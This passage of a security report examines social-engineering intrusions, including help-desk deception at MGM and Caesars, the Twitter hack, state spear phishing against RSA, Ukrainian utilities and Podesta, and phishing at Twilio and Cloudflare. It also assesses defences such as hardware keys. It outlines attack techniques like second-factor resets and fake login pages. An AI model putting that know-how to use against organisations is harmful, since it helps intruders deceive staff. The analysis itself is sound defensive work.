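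After an employee briefly deleted President Trump's account in 2017, Twitter restricted access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the attackers hijacked Biden's account but not Trump's. This is weak evidence that the restriction worked, since the attackers may never have tried to take over Trump's account. Gambaryan also lists Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister of Israel, among the owners of compromised accounts, so the restriction either did not cover him or did not work.

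Twitter, which had a reason to make the attack sound difficult, called it "a significant and concerted attempt" to mislead employees. The regulator called it unsophisticated and, according to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*, used it to argue that social media companies needed a regulator of their own, which gave it a reason to make the attack sound easy. The known facts are closer to the regulator's version, at least about the technique.

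### What happened afterwards

Twitter immediately reduced the number of people who could use its internal tools, and warned users that it would answer support requests more slowly as a result. By September it had tightened the checks on employees with access, expanded its monitoring for suspicious logins and introduced two mandatory training courses for people who handled non-public information. It also hired a new security chief, Rinki Seth, and said it was speeding up a rollout of security keys that it had begun before the attack. In 2021 Twitter reported that all 5,500 internal employee accounts used the keys, after a changeover of less than three months, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

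Authorities identified Clark and two other suspects in about two weeks, partly by tracing bitcoin payments. In March 2021 Clark agreed to three years in a juvenile facility and three years of probation. The Record's *Teenage Twitter hacker pleads guilty, will serve 3 years in prison* (2021) notes that this was the longest total term available under Florida's law for young offenders. Saving Journalism cites a *New York Times* report that a 16-year-old from Massachusetts had played at least as significant a role as Clark.

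The Justice Department's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* (2020) announced federal charges against two alleged middlemen, Mason Sheppard, 19, from Britain, and Nima Fazeli, 22, from Florida. Saving Journalism argues that both had only helped to sell usernames and knew nothing of the bitcoin fraud. Joseph O'Connor, a British customer who had agreed to pay $10,000 for one account, received five years in prison in 2023. His sentence also covered a cryptocurrency theft of about $794,000, stalking and several other crimes.

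## MGM Resorts, September 2023: the help desk deceived

In September 2023, a cyberattack disrupted MGM Resorts, which runs the Bellagio, the MGM Grand and other casinos in Las Vegas. Slot machines stopped working, hotel websites went offline, and the company estimated the damage at about $100 million. There is fairly good evidence that the attackers deceived a help desk. In a widely repeated story, they got in with a ten-minute call to MGM's help desk, but the reported length of the call comes from an anonymous source, and the group that claimed the attack denied speaking to anyone.

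### Why help desks are vulnerable

A help desk restores access to people who cannot prove their identity in the usual way, so its agents have to rely on other details, such as a date of birth, an employee number or a manager's name. An attacker can look up or buy much of this information.

Almost all callers are genuine, so strict checks mostly burden real employees. If one reset request in 10,000 came from an impostor and a stricter check wrongly turned away 1% of genuine employees, the help desk would lock out about 100 employees for every impostor who called.

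Hardware keys would have stopped the phone attack on Twitter's employees, but they don't help if an attacker can deceive a help desk agent into removing a key from an account and registering a new device. The Stack found an earlier interview in which MGM's then head of security called password resets "our biggest challenge" in introducing multi-factor logins, and said the company had learned this the hard way.

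### From a phone call to control of the logins

MGM used Okta, a service that lets employees log in once to reach many of their employer's applications. An administrator of such a service can decide who gets into almost every other system, so an administrator's account is far more valuable than an ordinary employee's.

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023), a warning first published about a week before the MGM attack, describes repeated calls to its US customers' help desks. The callers apparently either had the passwords of powerful accounts already or could manipulate the customer's user directory to get around the password check. They asked the help desk to reset every second factor on an administrator's account. Once inside, they gave other accounts higher privileges and reset the second factors of existing administrators. They also connected a second login service they controlled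 and used it to enter applications as other employees.

So the call supplied only the second factor. The attackers needed a password or some access to the directory beforehand, and considerable technical skill afterwards.

The most detailed account of what happened inside MGM comes from the attackers. *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (Dissent, 2023) reproduced a statement issued on 14 September by ALPHV, a ransomware group also known as BlackCat. According to the statement, the intruders had been in MGM's network since Friday, 8 September. They had copied scrambled passwords from a server that manages user accounts. When they could not unscramble a password, they collected it from the servers that connected MGM's network to Okta. They also had the highest administrator rights in Okta and in MGM's part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

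ALPHV says MGM discovered them and shut down its Okta servers, then blocked all access to its Okta system on Sunday, but that this did not get them out. On Monday, 11 September, after failing to reach the company, they encrypted more than 100 hypervisors. A hypervisor runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, so the attack probably affected many more systems.

The statement is partly a negotiating tactic. ALPHV was threatening further attacks if MGM did not make a deal, so it had an interest in exaggerating its control and MGM's incompetence. But MGM's own filing supports ALPHV's claim that the company shut down systems itself and that this disrupted its properties. MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that the shutdown had kept the criminals away from customers' bank and payment card details.

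### What the attack cost MGM

MGM estimated that the incident reduced its September earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent by $100 million. The filing does not separate the effect of the company's defensive shutdown from that of any damage the attackers did. Occupancy at MGM's Las Vegas hotels fell to 88% that month, from 93% a year earlier, partly because customers could not book through the website and mobile apps.

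MGM also spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. It expected its insurance to cover all these losses, so its final cost may have been much lower. The attackers obtained personal information about some customers who had dealt with MGM before March 2019, including driving licence numbers and, for a limited number, Social Security and passport numbers.

### How good the evidence for the call is

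The story of the ten-minute call comes from vx-underground, an online malware archive whose operators have contacts among criminals. In a post that The Stack's *MGM Resorts’ ransomware attack started with a single phone call* quotes, vx-underground wrote that all ALPHV did was find an employee on LinkedIn and call the help desk.

ALPHV's statement does not mention a phone call or explain how the group got in. It denies that anyone from the group had spoken to journalists or other outsiders. Dissent concluded that the LinkedIn story was unconfirmed and possibly refuted, although vx-underground had not retracted it. Even if the call took place as described, the post wrongly suggested that the attackers did nothing else, since by their own account they spent three days working inside the network before encrypting anything.

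MGM's filing mentions neither a help desk nor a call. The best evidence comes from Okta. In TechTarget's *Okta*, published the same month, an Okta spokesperson confirms that MGM was the fifth victim of the campaign described in Okta's warning. Reuters' *Hackers who breached casino giants MGM, Caesars also hit 3 other firms* (2023) reports an interview in which Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, said that the attackers had reached MGM's Okta system.

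Okta could see some of what had happened in its customers' systems and was working with the official investigations. It also had a commercial reason to emphasise that the callers had deceived its customers' staff, since the alternative might have been a flaw in its own product. The attackers probably deceived MGM's help desk, but nobody has published a recording or a detailed account of the call.

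Many reports attribute the calls to Scattered Spider, a loose, English-speaking criminal group. Bradbury described Scattered Spider and ALPHV as "business associates or affiliates". A caller from Scattered Spider could have talked to vx-underground without ALPHV's knowledge, which would reconcile the two accounts, but this is a guess.

It is also hard to say how well defended MGM was. Michigan Public (2023) quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant saying that the group's methods were challenging even for many organisations with mature security programmes. But if a single help desk agent could reset a top administrator's second factor, as in Okta's description, MGM did not require several people to approve sensitive actions, a control RAND expects at SL3.

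### Caesars, attacked three weeks earlier

Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, was one of the four earlier victims in Okta's warning. Its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing to the US securities regulator, attributes the break-in to a social engineering attack on an outside company that provided its IT support. Deception is better documented at Caesars than at MGM because Caesars itself confirmed it.

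| | Caesars | MGM |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | 18 August | 8 September, according to ALPHV |
| People deceived | An outside IT support company | Probably the help desk |
| Data taken | Loyalty programme database | Records of some customers from before March 2019 |
| Hotels and casinos | No disruption | Disruption at some properties |
| Known or reported cost | Ransom of about $15 million, plus undisclosed expenses | About $100 million in earnings, plus less than $10 million in fees |

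Caesars saw suspicious activity on 19 August, according to its notice to the Maryland Attorney General. In a notice to the Maine Attorney General, it said that the intruders had entered on 18 August and had begun copying data around 23 August. Caesars had about four days between the first warning and the theft. It says that it responded promptly, but the intruders still took the database.

SiliconANGLE (2023) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the attackers demanded $30 million and that Caesars paid about half. In its filing, Caesars said only that it had taken steps to have the stolen data deleted and could not guarantee the result.

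The two attacks were too different for the comparison to show that paying would have been cheaper for MGM. Thieves took data from Caesars, but its casinos kept running, while MGM had to shut down systems to contain intruders who controlled its logins. By ALPHV's account, MGM began shutting down systems before the ransomware was deployed, so paying afterwards could not have prevented all of the disruption.

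### Clorox, Marks and Spencer and Transport for London

Attackers also broke into Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, in August 2023. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for about $380 million. Its complaint quotes recorded calls in which agents gave a caller new passwords and reset his multi-factor login without verifying his identity. If the quotations are representative, the caller needed little skill at persuasion, because the agents asked him no difficult questions. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for limited help-desk work, and that Clorox was responsible for its own cybersecurity.

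In April 2025, an attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer stopped its online orders for more than six weeks. The company estimated that the attack would reduce its annual profit by about £300 million. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in through what he called sophisticated impersonation involving a third party, but he did not describe the conversation. Clorox, Caesars and Marks and Spencer all mentioned an outside company when explaining how the intruders got in. A contractor's agent may serve several clients and know few of their employees personally, which makes it harder to notice an impostor.

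The attack on Transport for London, which runs much of the capital's public transport, shows how persistent such attackers can be. In *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026), a senior officer of the UK's National Crime Agency says that two teenagers got in on 31 August 2024 after buying or finding partial login details on criminal marketplaces and using social engineering to request a reset of the second factor. The officer says they needed "multiple attempts" to get the reset.

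The attack cost Transport for London £29 million in losses and recovery, and the organisation says it lost a further £10 million in income. Trains and buses kept running, but the intruders accessed data from the refund system for Oyster travel cards. Transport for London also shut down bookings for a bus service used by people with disabilities.

### The Salesforce thefts of 2025

The campaign that Mandiant traced in the first half of 2025 targeted companies that kept their customer records with Salesforce, a provider of sales software. Like the callers at Twitter, these callers posed as IT support rather than as employees who needed its help. They had employees connect an altered version of a Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk, so they did not need a flaw in Salesforce's software.

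A company could have prevented these thefts by letting only a few administrators connect new applications. Stricter checks at the help desk would not have prevented them, because the callers never had to contact the help desk.

Google, which owns Mandiant, disclosed in August 2025 that callers had obtained data from one of its Salesforce databases in a similar way. Google is much better defended than a typical company, so the case shows that voice phishing can work against strong defences. But the stolen records were mostly business contact details, and the case provides little evidence about whether callers could reach Google's most sensitive systems.

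### Arrests and convictions

Courts have sentenced several members of Scattered Spider, but mostly for attacks other than the one on MGM. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) announced the sentence of Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee. He had conspired to break into at least a dozen companies through text-message phishing and to steal more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals.

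Buchanan was the last of five defendants to be sentenced. According to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026), the others got between two and ten years. Martin includes the MGM attack among the charges, but the conspiracy in Buchanan's plea agreement ended in April 2023, five months before the attack.

Owen Flowers, 18, and Thalha Jubair, 20, each received five and a half years in July 2026 for the attack on Transport for London. Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, cites sources close to the investigation who said that Flowers was also involved in the MGM attack, and that he was one of four people arrested over the attacks on the retailers Marks and Spencer, Harrods and the Co-op.

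US prosecutors accuse Jubair and other Scattered Spider members of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025. They put the ransom payments at $115 million or more, according to Krebs's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026). In a separate case, Reuters' *Suspected member of “Scattered Spider” hacking group extradited to US from Finland* (2026) reports that Peter Stokes, 19, faces conspiracy, computer intrusion and fraud charges in Illinois.

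Earlier police action had not stopped either man in the London case. Flowers received an official warning in October 2023 and turned down training in computer misuse law. Jubair was already under a youth rehabilitation order for offences connected with another hacking group, Lapsus$. Prison will presumably keep them from making calls for a while, but others can easily take up the method because it needs so little equipment.

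### New checks, and whether they work

Okta advised its customers to have help desks verify callers visually, for example on a video call. It also recommended that a second person approve temporary access to the most powerful roles, and that the system notify security staff whenever someone resets all of an account's second factors. On 9 September 2023, the day after the intruders say they entered MGM's systems, Okta added that companies should prevent ordinary help-desk staff from changing top administrators' accounts.

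This last measure is probably the most reliable, because it works even if the caller convinces the agent. A visual check still depends on the agent's judgement and on a trustworthy picture for comparison. A company that restricts its agents still needs a way to help an administrator who has lost his phone, but a slow and careful procedure is easier to set up for a few dozen people than for the whole staff.

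Nobody appears to have published a comparison of break-ins at companies with and without such checks. Caesars says it made sure its IT support company took corrective measures, but does not say what they were or whether anyone tested them. Voice phishing still accounted for 11% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, so the changes had not ended the problem. They may have protected the companies that made them, however, if attackers moved on to others.

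The repeated attempts at Transport for London suggest that something stopped the attackers at first, though it is not known whether agents refused the callers or the attempts failed for another reason. A check that stops most impostors can still fail against a persistent one. If agents refuse 80% of impostors and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they refuse 98%, the chance is still 18%.

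A help desk can remove much of this advantage by recording refusals. After one failed attempt, it could block further resets for the account until the employee's manager confirms the request through a known number. Ten calls about the same employee would then give the attacker little more than one chance, though he could still impersonate other employees.

After the attack on its systems, Transport for London required more than 27,000 employees to reset their passwords in person. Stolen personal details and a convincing voice are of little use to an impostor who has to appear at an office with identification. But a company with employees in many countries could hardly require this every time somebody forgets a password.

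## Spear phishing in state intrusions, from RSA in 2011 to the turn to software flaws

The intruders at Twitter and Transport for London were mostly teenagers. Intelligence services have much more money, time and technical skill, and can develop or buy exploits that few criminals could afford. Through most of the 2010s they still usually got in by emailing an employee, but in Verizon's recent figures they usually start by exploiting a software flaw.

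### RSA, March 2011

The security company RSA, owned by the data storage firm EMC, made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute. Many banks, governments and arms manufacturers used them as a second factor. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number, so anyone who obtains that number can calculate them too.

On 3 March 2011, attackers emailed one EMC employee and copied in three others, possibly in human resources. According to eWeek's *F-Secure Analyzes Malicious Excel Spreadsheet That Penetrated RSA's Network*, they forged the sender's address to make the email appear to come from Beyond.com, a recruiting website. Its subject was a recruitment plan for 2011, and a spreadsheet of the same name was attached.

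The mail filter put the message in the junk folder, but one of the four recipients retrieved it and opened the attachment. The employee saw a blank spreadsheet with a single checkbox. The file also contained a Flash object, a small multimedia program that ran as soon as the spreadsheet opened and exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player. In eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*, RSA's Uri Rivner explains that the exploit gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

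The remaining steps were technical. The attackers installed a remote access tool, gained higher privileges and moved on to more valuable systems. According to Virus Bulletin (2011), a trade publication on malware, they then packed files into password-protected archives, sent them to a hacked server outside the company, collected them from there and then deleted them from the server.

Adobe warned of the flaw on 14 March. Three days later RSA announced the theft and called the attack "extremely sophisticated", according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2011). Adobe released a patch a few days after that.

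The email that delivered the sophisticated exploit was itself unsophisticated. We know this because Timo Hirvonen, an analyst at the Finnish security company F-Secure, found the whole message after spending five months searching tens of millions of malware samples for the spreadsheet. Somebody, most likely an employee, had uploaded it.

The attack needed both the deception and the software flaw, since opening a blank spreadsheet would have done no harm without the flaw. Many exploits of that period targeted programs on employees' computers, such as Flash, Office and web browsers. These exploits worked only if someone opened a file or visited a page, so attackers used phishing to deliver them.

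In June 2011 RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. EMC spent $66 million in one quarter on its response to the breach, which included replacing customers' tokens.

### The Ukrainian power companies, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. SANS and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, compiled the main public study, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from public sources. US prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack.

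The phishing had begun months earlier. E&E News' *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* describes emails that reached the companies in large numbers that summer. Employees who opened the attached document saw a request to "enable content". Microsoft Office blocks macros, which are small programs inside documents, until the user clicks a button with those words. Clicking it switched off this protection and installed a malicious program called BlackEnergy on the employees' office computers, so the attackers needed no software flaw.

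Over the following months, the attackers looked for passwords and a route from the office computers to the control rooms, perhaps using further spear phishing. The connection between the two apparently did not require two-factor authentication. On the day of the attack, they used stolen logins to operate the control systems remotely, as Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* reports, and disconnected at least 27 substations. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the power cut. Finally, they erased much of the companies' data, which slowed the investigation, according to eWeek.

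Staff restored the power within a few hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. Phishing had given the attackers access to only some ordinary office computers. To cause the power cut, they also had to steal logins and learn how each company's control system worked, which took them about half a year. Requiring a second authentication factor on the connection to the control rooms could have stopped them long after the phishing had succeeded.

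### John Podesta and the Democratic Party, 2016

In July 2018, a US grand jury indicted twelve GRU officers for breaking into the accounts and networks of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the Democratic Party. Russia denies involvement, and none of the officers has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. But the indictment gives unusually precise dates and steps for the intrusions.

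According to the indictment, the officers targeted more than 300 people. On 19 March 2016 they sent John Podesta, the campaign's chairman, an email that looked like a security warning from Google and told him to change his password through a link. Somebody followed the instructions, and within two days the officers had copied more than 50,000 emails from his account without malware or further intrusion.

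Podesta's staff were suspicious of the message. *The New York Times* reported in December 2016 that an aide had asked a computer technician, Charles Delavan, about it, and that he had replied that it was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". His reply included the address of Google's real password page and advice to turn on a second factor, but somebody used the link in the original email instead.

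The officers had to do more to get into the party's networks. On 6 April they emailed an employee of the committee that supports Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. She clicked on a link and entered her password, which they used six days later to enter the committee's network. On at least ten computers they installed X-Agent, a program that records keystrokes and takes screenshots. They used it to capture the login of an employee who also had access to the network of the Democratic National Committee, the party's central organisation. They entered that network on 18 April, apparently without deceiving anyone else, and eventually reached about 33 of its computers and stole thousands of emails from its mail server.

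In June 2016 the security company Secureworks counted 213 of the attackers' links, aimed at 108 campaign addresses. Somebody had clicked on 20 of the links (9%), and not everyone who clicks also enters a password. But the officers could manage with a much lower success rate. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of giving away a password, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

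Another Russian agency had also broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. According to the *Times*, an FBI agent phoned in September 2015 to warn about the intrusion, but the IT contractor who took the call could not tell whether the agent was genuine and did little. An organisation without a reliable way to check callers can dismiss a real warning as well as trust an impostor.

### Verizon's espionage figures

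Verizon's reports from the 2010s suggest that these cases were typical, but the figures since 2025 look very different. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) reports social engineering of any kind in only about a quarter of espionage incidents.

| Edition | Finding about espionage |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Phishing in more than 95% of state-affiliated espionage attacks |
| 2015 | Phishing in more than two-thirds of incidents |
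| 2019 | Phishing in 78% of incidents |
| 2025 | Exploits the first step in 70% of breaches |
| 2026 | Social engineering at some stage in about 25% of incidents |

The 2025 figure covers only the first step of an attack, while the others count deception at any stage. An attack like the one on RSA would count as phishing in the older editions even though it depended on a zero-day. But the 2026 figure is much lower than the 2019 one despite including other forms of social engineering, so a change of definition cannot explain the drop.

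A change in the sample might explain much of it. Espionage accounted for 17% of breaches in the 2025 edition, and ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, reports that Verizon found a 163% rise in such cases. Verizon attributed the rise partly to changes in its contributors. If one year's data contained 100 espionage cases, 78 of them with phishing, and new contributors added 163 cases that all began with exploits, the share with phishing would fall from 78% to 30%, although spies had phished as often as before.

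Espionage was a motive in 13% of breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The share fell from 17%, but Verizon also added thousands of criminal cases to its data, so states did not necessarily spy less.

The closest 2026 counterpart to the 70% figure is indirect. State-affiliated attackers were involved in about 35% of breaches of government bodies, where Verizon found that exploits began 40% of breaches and phishing began 20%. In Asia and the Pacific, where the state-affiliated share was 36%, exploits began 42% and phishing 15%. In North America, where only 3% of breaches had an espionage motive, exploits began 30% and phishing 12%. Exploits were thus more common where states were more active, but phishing was not rarer there. The comparison is also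 weak because all these figures include ordinary crime, and exploits began 42% of breaches in retail, where most attackers wanted money.

Exploiting software flaws has probably overtaken phishing as the usual way in for state attackers, but Verizon's data cannot show how much of the shift came from attackers changing their habits and how much from changes in the sample.

### Why states turned to internet-facing devices

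Firewalls, which control the traffic entering a network, and VPN gateways are often called edge devices. They have to be reachable from the internet, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in one can attack it without persuading an employee to open anything.

Mandiant reports that espionage groups deliberately target VPNs and routers, where intruders are harder to detect because these devices typically lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. In Verizon's 2025 report, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of exploit targets, up from 3% a year earlier. Organisations fully patched only about 54% of the edge-device flaws during the year.

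Faster patching would help less than this suggests. Mandiant estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. Attacks also continue after the patch. Mandiant found that at least four groups had probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP issued a patch in April 2025. Six more groups used it afterwards, including several that Mandiant suspects of spying for China.

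Meanwhile, email attacks became harder. Adobe retired Flash at the end of 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in files from the internet. The attachments that worked against RSA and the Ukrainian power companies would probably fail on an up-to-date office computer.

In January 2021, attackers began exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, which many organisations ran on their own machines. They could take over a server, read its mail and leave a hidden way back in without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a Chinese state group it called Hafnium, and released patches on 2 March. Other groups were soon attacking every unpatched server they could find. Early reports estimated at least 30,000 victims in the United States alone. Attackers can scan the internet for vulnerable servers automatically,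 whereas a spear-phishing campaign on that scale would have required messages written for people at 30,000 organisations.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, is a less clear case. By the end of 2024 it had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies and collected records of customers' calls. In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and allied countries reported that the group had achieved considerable success with publicly known flaws in routers and other network devices, and that they had not seen it use zero-days. A patch for one of the flaws had been available since 2018.

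Cisco, which makes many such routers, had given a different account that February. It said it had found signs that intruders exploited a Cisco flaw in only one of the cases it investigated. In the others, they had logged in with real credentials, and Cisco did not know how they had obtained all of them. Cisco had a commercial reason to emphasise stolen logins over flaws in its products, but if it is right, the group could have obtained some of those logins by deceiving people. The companies were also poorly protected in places, and a White House official said that a single administrator's account at one of them had access to more than 100,000 routers.

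### Entry through a supplier

A state can also break into a supplier to reach its customers. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, did this with SolarWinds, a Texan company whose Orion program helps organisations manage their networks. The intruders hid a back door in Orion's official updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed from March 2020. They then chose about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies for further intrusion.

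The customers' employees had installed a genuine update from the supplier, as security experts advise, rather than fallen for a suspicious message. Nobody has established publicly how the SVR first got into SolarWinds. The company considered a flaw in another firm's product, password guessing and phishing as possible routes, so the campaign may or may not have started with a deception.

An alert employee helped uncover the intrusion in late 2020, after the security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone for one worker's logins. Staff asked him, and he said the phone was not his.

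Silk Typhoon, another Chinese state group, combined the two routes when it broke into the US Treasury in 2024. According to Verizon, it exploited a flaw in a Treasury supplier's cloud-based support service.

### North Korean recruiters and IT workers

States still put a great deal of effort into deceiving people, often over weeks or months. Verizon describes attackers who pose as recruiters and approach employees of the organisation they want to enter. During the supposed hiring process, they ask about the employee's work, or have a programmer download and fix code that contains malware. The programmer may do this at home on a personal computer, but such computers often hold logins for the employer's systems.

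North Korea has made billions of dollars from hacking cryptocurrency companies, partly through social engineering. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest known cryptocurrency theft. They got in through Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. Safe's investigation found that one of its developers had run a malicious programming project, probably after the attackers tricked the developer into downloading it. The attackers then took over the developer's active session with Safe's cloud provider, which let them bypass its multi-factor login.

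From there they altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. Bybit required several people to approve each one, as RAND recommends for sensitive actions at SL3. Joint approval is much less useful when everyone relies on the same falsified page. The approvers all saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the funds.

North Korea also gets its own people hired for remote jobs. Local accomplices keep the employer's laptops running at an address in the country where the worker claims to live. Verizon estimates that the workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities. A typical worker uses three to five at a time, which suggests 3,000 to 5,000 workers. However, Verizon says only that the number could be in the low thousands and that the estimate is very uncertain.

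Most of these workers have sought programming jobs, but some now apply for marketing and human resources jobs. Several employers were surprised to learn that some of their best new recruits were among these workers. Their main purpose seems to be earning wages for the North Korean government. Other companies have suggested that the workers also give state hackers access to their employers' systems, but Verizon did not have enough data to confirm this.

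North Korean IT workers made up more than half of the insiders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations and were behind at least 3% of all cases, half as many as email phishing. Mandiant names them, along with long-running espionage, as a main reason the median time intruders went unnoticed rose by three days from the year before. Hardware keys and prompt patching do little against such workers, because the employer itself gives them an account, a laptop and a legitimate reason to use its systems. The employer has to detect the deception during hiring or limit what any single employee can do.

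### Whether states have to phish

In most of these cases, states seem to have phished because it was enough. In 2015, researchers found that the GRU group later blamed for the 2016 email to Podesta was using zero-days in Flash and Windows. The group could probably have attacked the campaign with more expensive tools, but a fake Google warning cost almost nothing, and using a zero-day would have risked revealing the flaw. States also moved to edge devices when these offered an easy way in, so people were not the only weak point.

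For some targets, though, deception may have been close to necessary. Podesta's emails were on Google's servers, which are among the best-protected in the world. Breaking into them would have been very hard even for a state, but the attackers needed only his password. Mandiant's cloud investigations found deception much more often than exploits, which fits this explanation. Bybit's transfers also depended on people's approval, so the attackers had to trick those people into approving the wrong thing. Systems with no internet connection, such as those running the Iranian centrifuges that the Stuxnet program sabotaged, pose a different problem.

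The public record may also exaggerate how much states rely on phishing. A phishing email can survive in a mailbox or a malware collection for years, as RSA's did, while a good exploit against a router may leave no trace that anyone is looking for. But the record also omits most failed phishing campaigns, as breach statistics do.

Most of the victims were also not well defended. Podesta's account required only a password, and the Ukrainian companies' control systems apparently did too. RSA was a security company and its filter had caught the email, so its breach is better evidence that deception can help to defeat a hardened target, but the attackers also needed a zero-day. If Podesta had used a hardware key, his stolen password would not have been enough, and the GRU would have had to get into his computer or find someone else who had the emails.

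## Twilio and Cloudflare, August 2022: one phishing campaign, two outcomes

In the summer of 2022, the same group apparently sent similar phishing text messages to employees of two American technology companies: Twilio, which sends texts and makes calls for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites. The messages linked to fake login pages, where employees of both companies entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio but not into Cloudflare, where every login also required a hardware key. Both companies published reports in August.

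### What happened at the two companies

According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees from mid-July. They posed as the IT department and typically wrote that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. The texts linked to a copy of Twilio's Okta login page. The attackers used the passwords they collected to get into Twilio's internal administrative tools and look up customers' data. Twilio noticed the intrusion on 4 August. The same people had probably obtained one employee's login by telephone in June, but Twilio removed them within 12 hours.

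Cloudflare (2022) reports that at least 76 of its employees received phishing texts within one minute on 20 July. The attackers had registered the false web address in the texts less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to find it. Three employees, 4% of the known recipients, entered their passwords.

| | Twilio | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Hundreds, from mid-July | To at least 76 employees, on 20 July |
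| Employees who entered passwords | "Some" | 3 |
| Second factor | Not stated; hardware keys for all staff afterwards | Hardware keys for every application |
| First warning | 4 August | Within about a minute |
| Customers affected | 209 of more than 270,000 | None |

The damage from the Twilio breach extended beyond the 209 affected customers, because some of them used Twilio to send login codes to their own users. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* describes how the attackers searched Twilio's system for 38 phone numbers, nearly all linked to one organisation. They had apparently already phished passwords from that organisation, and they used these to trigger text-message codes, which they then read in Twilio's system. They also added devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. According to BusinessGhana's *A huge phishing campaign has targeted over 130 companies*,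 the breach exposed as many as 1,900 accounts on the messaging service Signal.

Comparing the two outcomes can't isolate the effect of the security keys, because the companies differed in other ways too. Cloudflare's employees reported the texts almost immediately, and its security team blocked the phishing site's address on company devices within three minutes and warned all staff six minutes later. Twilio faced repeated waves of messages.

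Cloudflare's login records provide better evidence. They show that the attackers tried three correct passwords but failed to log in because they could not supply the second factor. Cloudflare did not finish resetting the passwords until about 45 minutes after the first texts, which would have left plenty of time to use a relayed code. Cloudflare used its report to advertise its own security products, but it buys its keys from other manufacturers. The same group targeted Okta's employees several times without getting into their accounts, which Okta attributes to its strict login policies.

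### Why the key stopped the login

Like the page used against Twitter's employees, the fake page sent each password to the attackers as soon as the employee typed it. It then asked for a login code, so requiring a code would not have kept them out. Okta also saw this group send repeated phone prompts, hoping a target would accept one.

A hardware key uses a different method, which Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, describe in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

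1. When the employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site's address. The private number stays in the key, and the site stores the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the page that the employee is visiting.
4. The employee touches the key or enters a PIN, and the key signs the challenge with the private number for that address.
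5. The site uses the public number to check the signature.

Attackers can copy a login page and forward a genuine challenge to it, but the browser still reports the false address. The security key has no private number for that address, so it cannot produce the signature that the real site needs. Even an employee who is fooled by the page has nothing useful to hand over. Passkeys work the same way but can be stored on a phone or computer, and some services copy them between a user's devices.

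Berladskyy and Aßmuth looked for ways around this protection. One attack they built redirected the victim's internet traffic and made the browser trust a forged certificate, so that the false page appeared at the genuine address. It required prior access to the victim's computer. Other researchers had demonstrated an attack that did not need such access, but the attacker had to be within Bluetooth range.

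Berladskyy and Aßmuth rated an attack as easy only if it avoided the passkey. For example, a phishing page can claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password instead. This works if the real site still accepts a password alone, which Cloudflare's did not.

### Google's results and later evidence

In early 2017, Google began requiring its employees to use hardware keys instead of codes from an app. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees since then. It gave no figure for earlier years, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some takeovers may have gone unnoticed. But Google is an attractive target for criminals and states, and if phishing had still worked regularly, somebody would probably have noticed.

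Google also studied attacks on its users' accounts for a year with two American universities. The resulting paper, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, covers more than 350,000 hijacking attempts. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, summarise how many attacks each extra check stopped:

| Extra check | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
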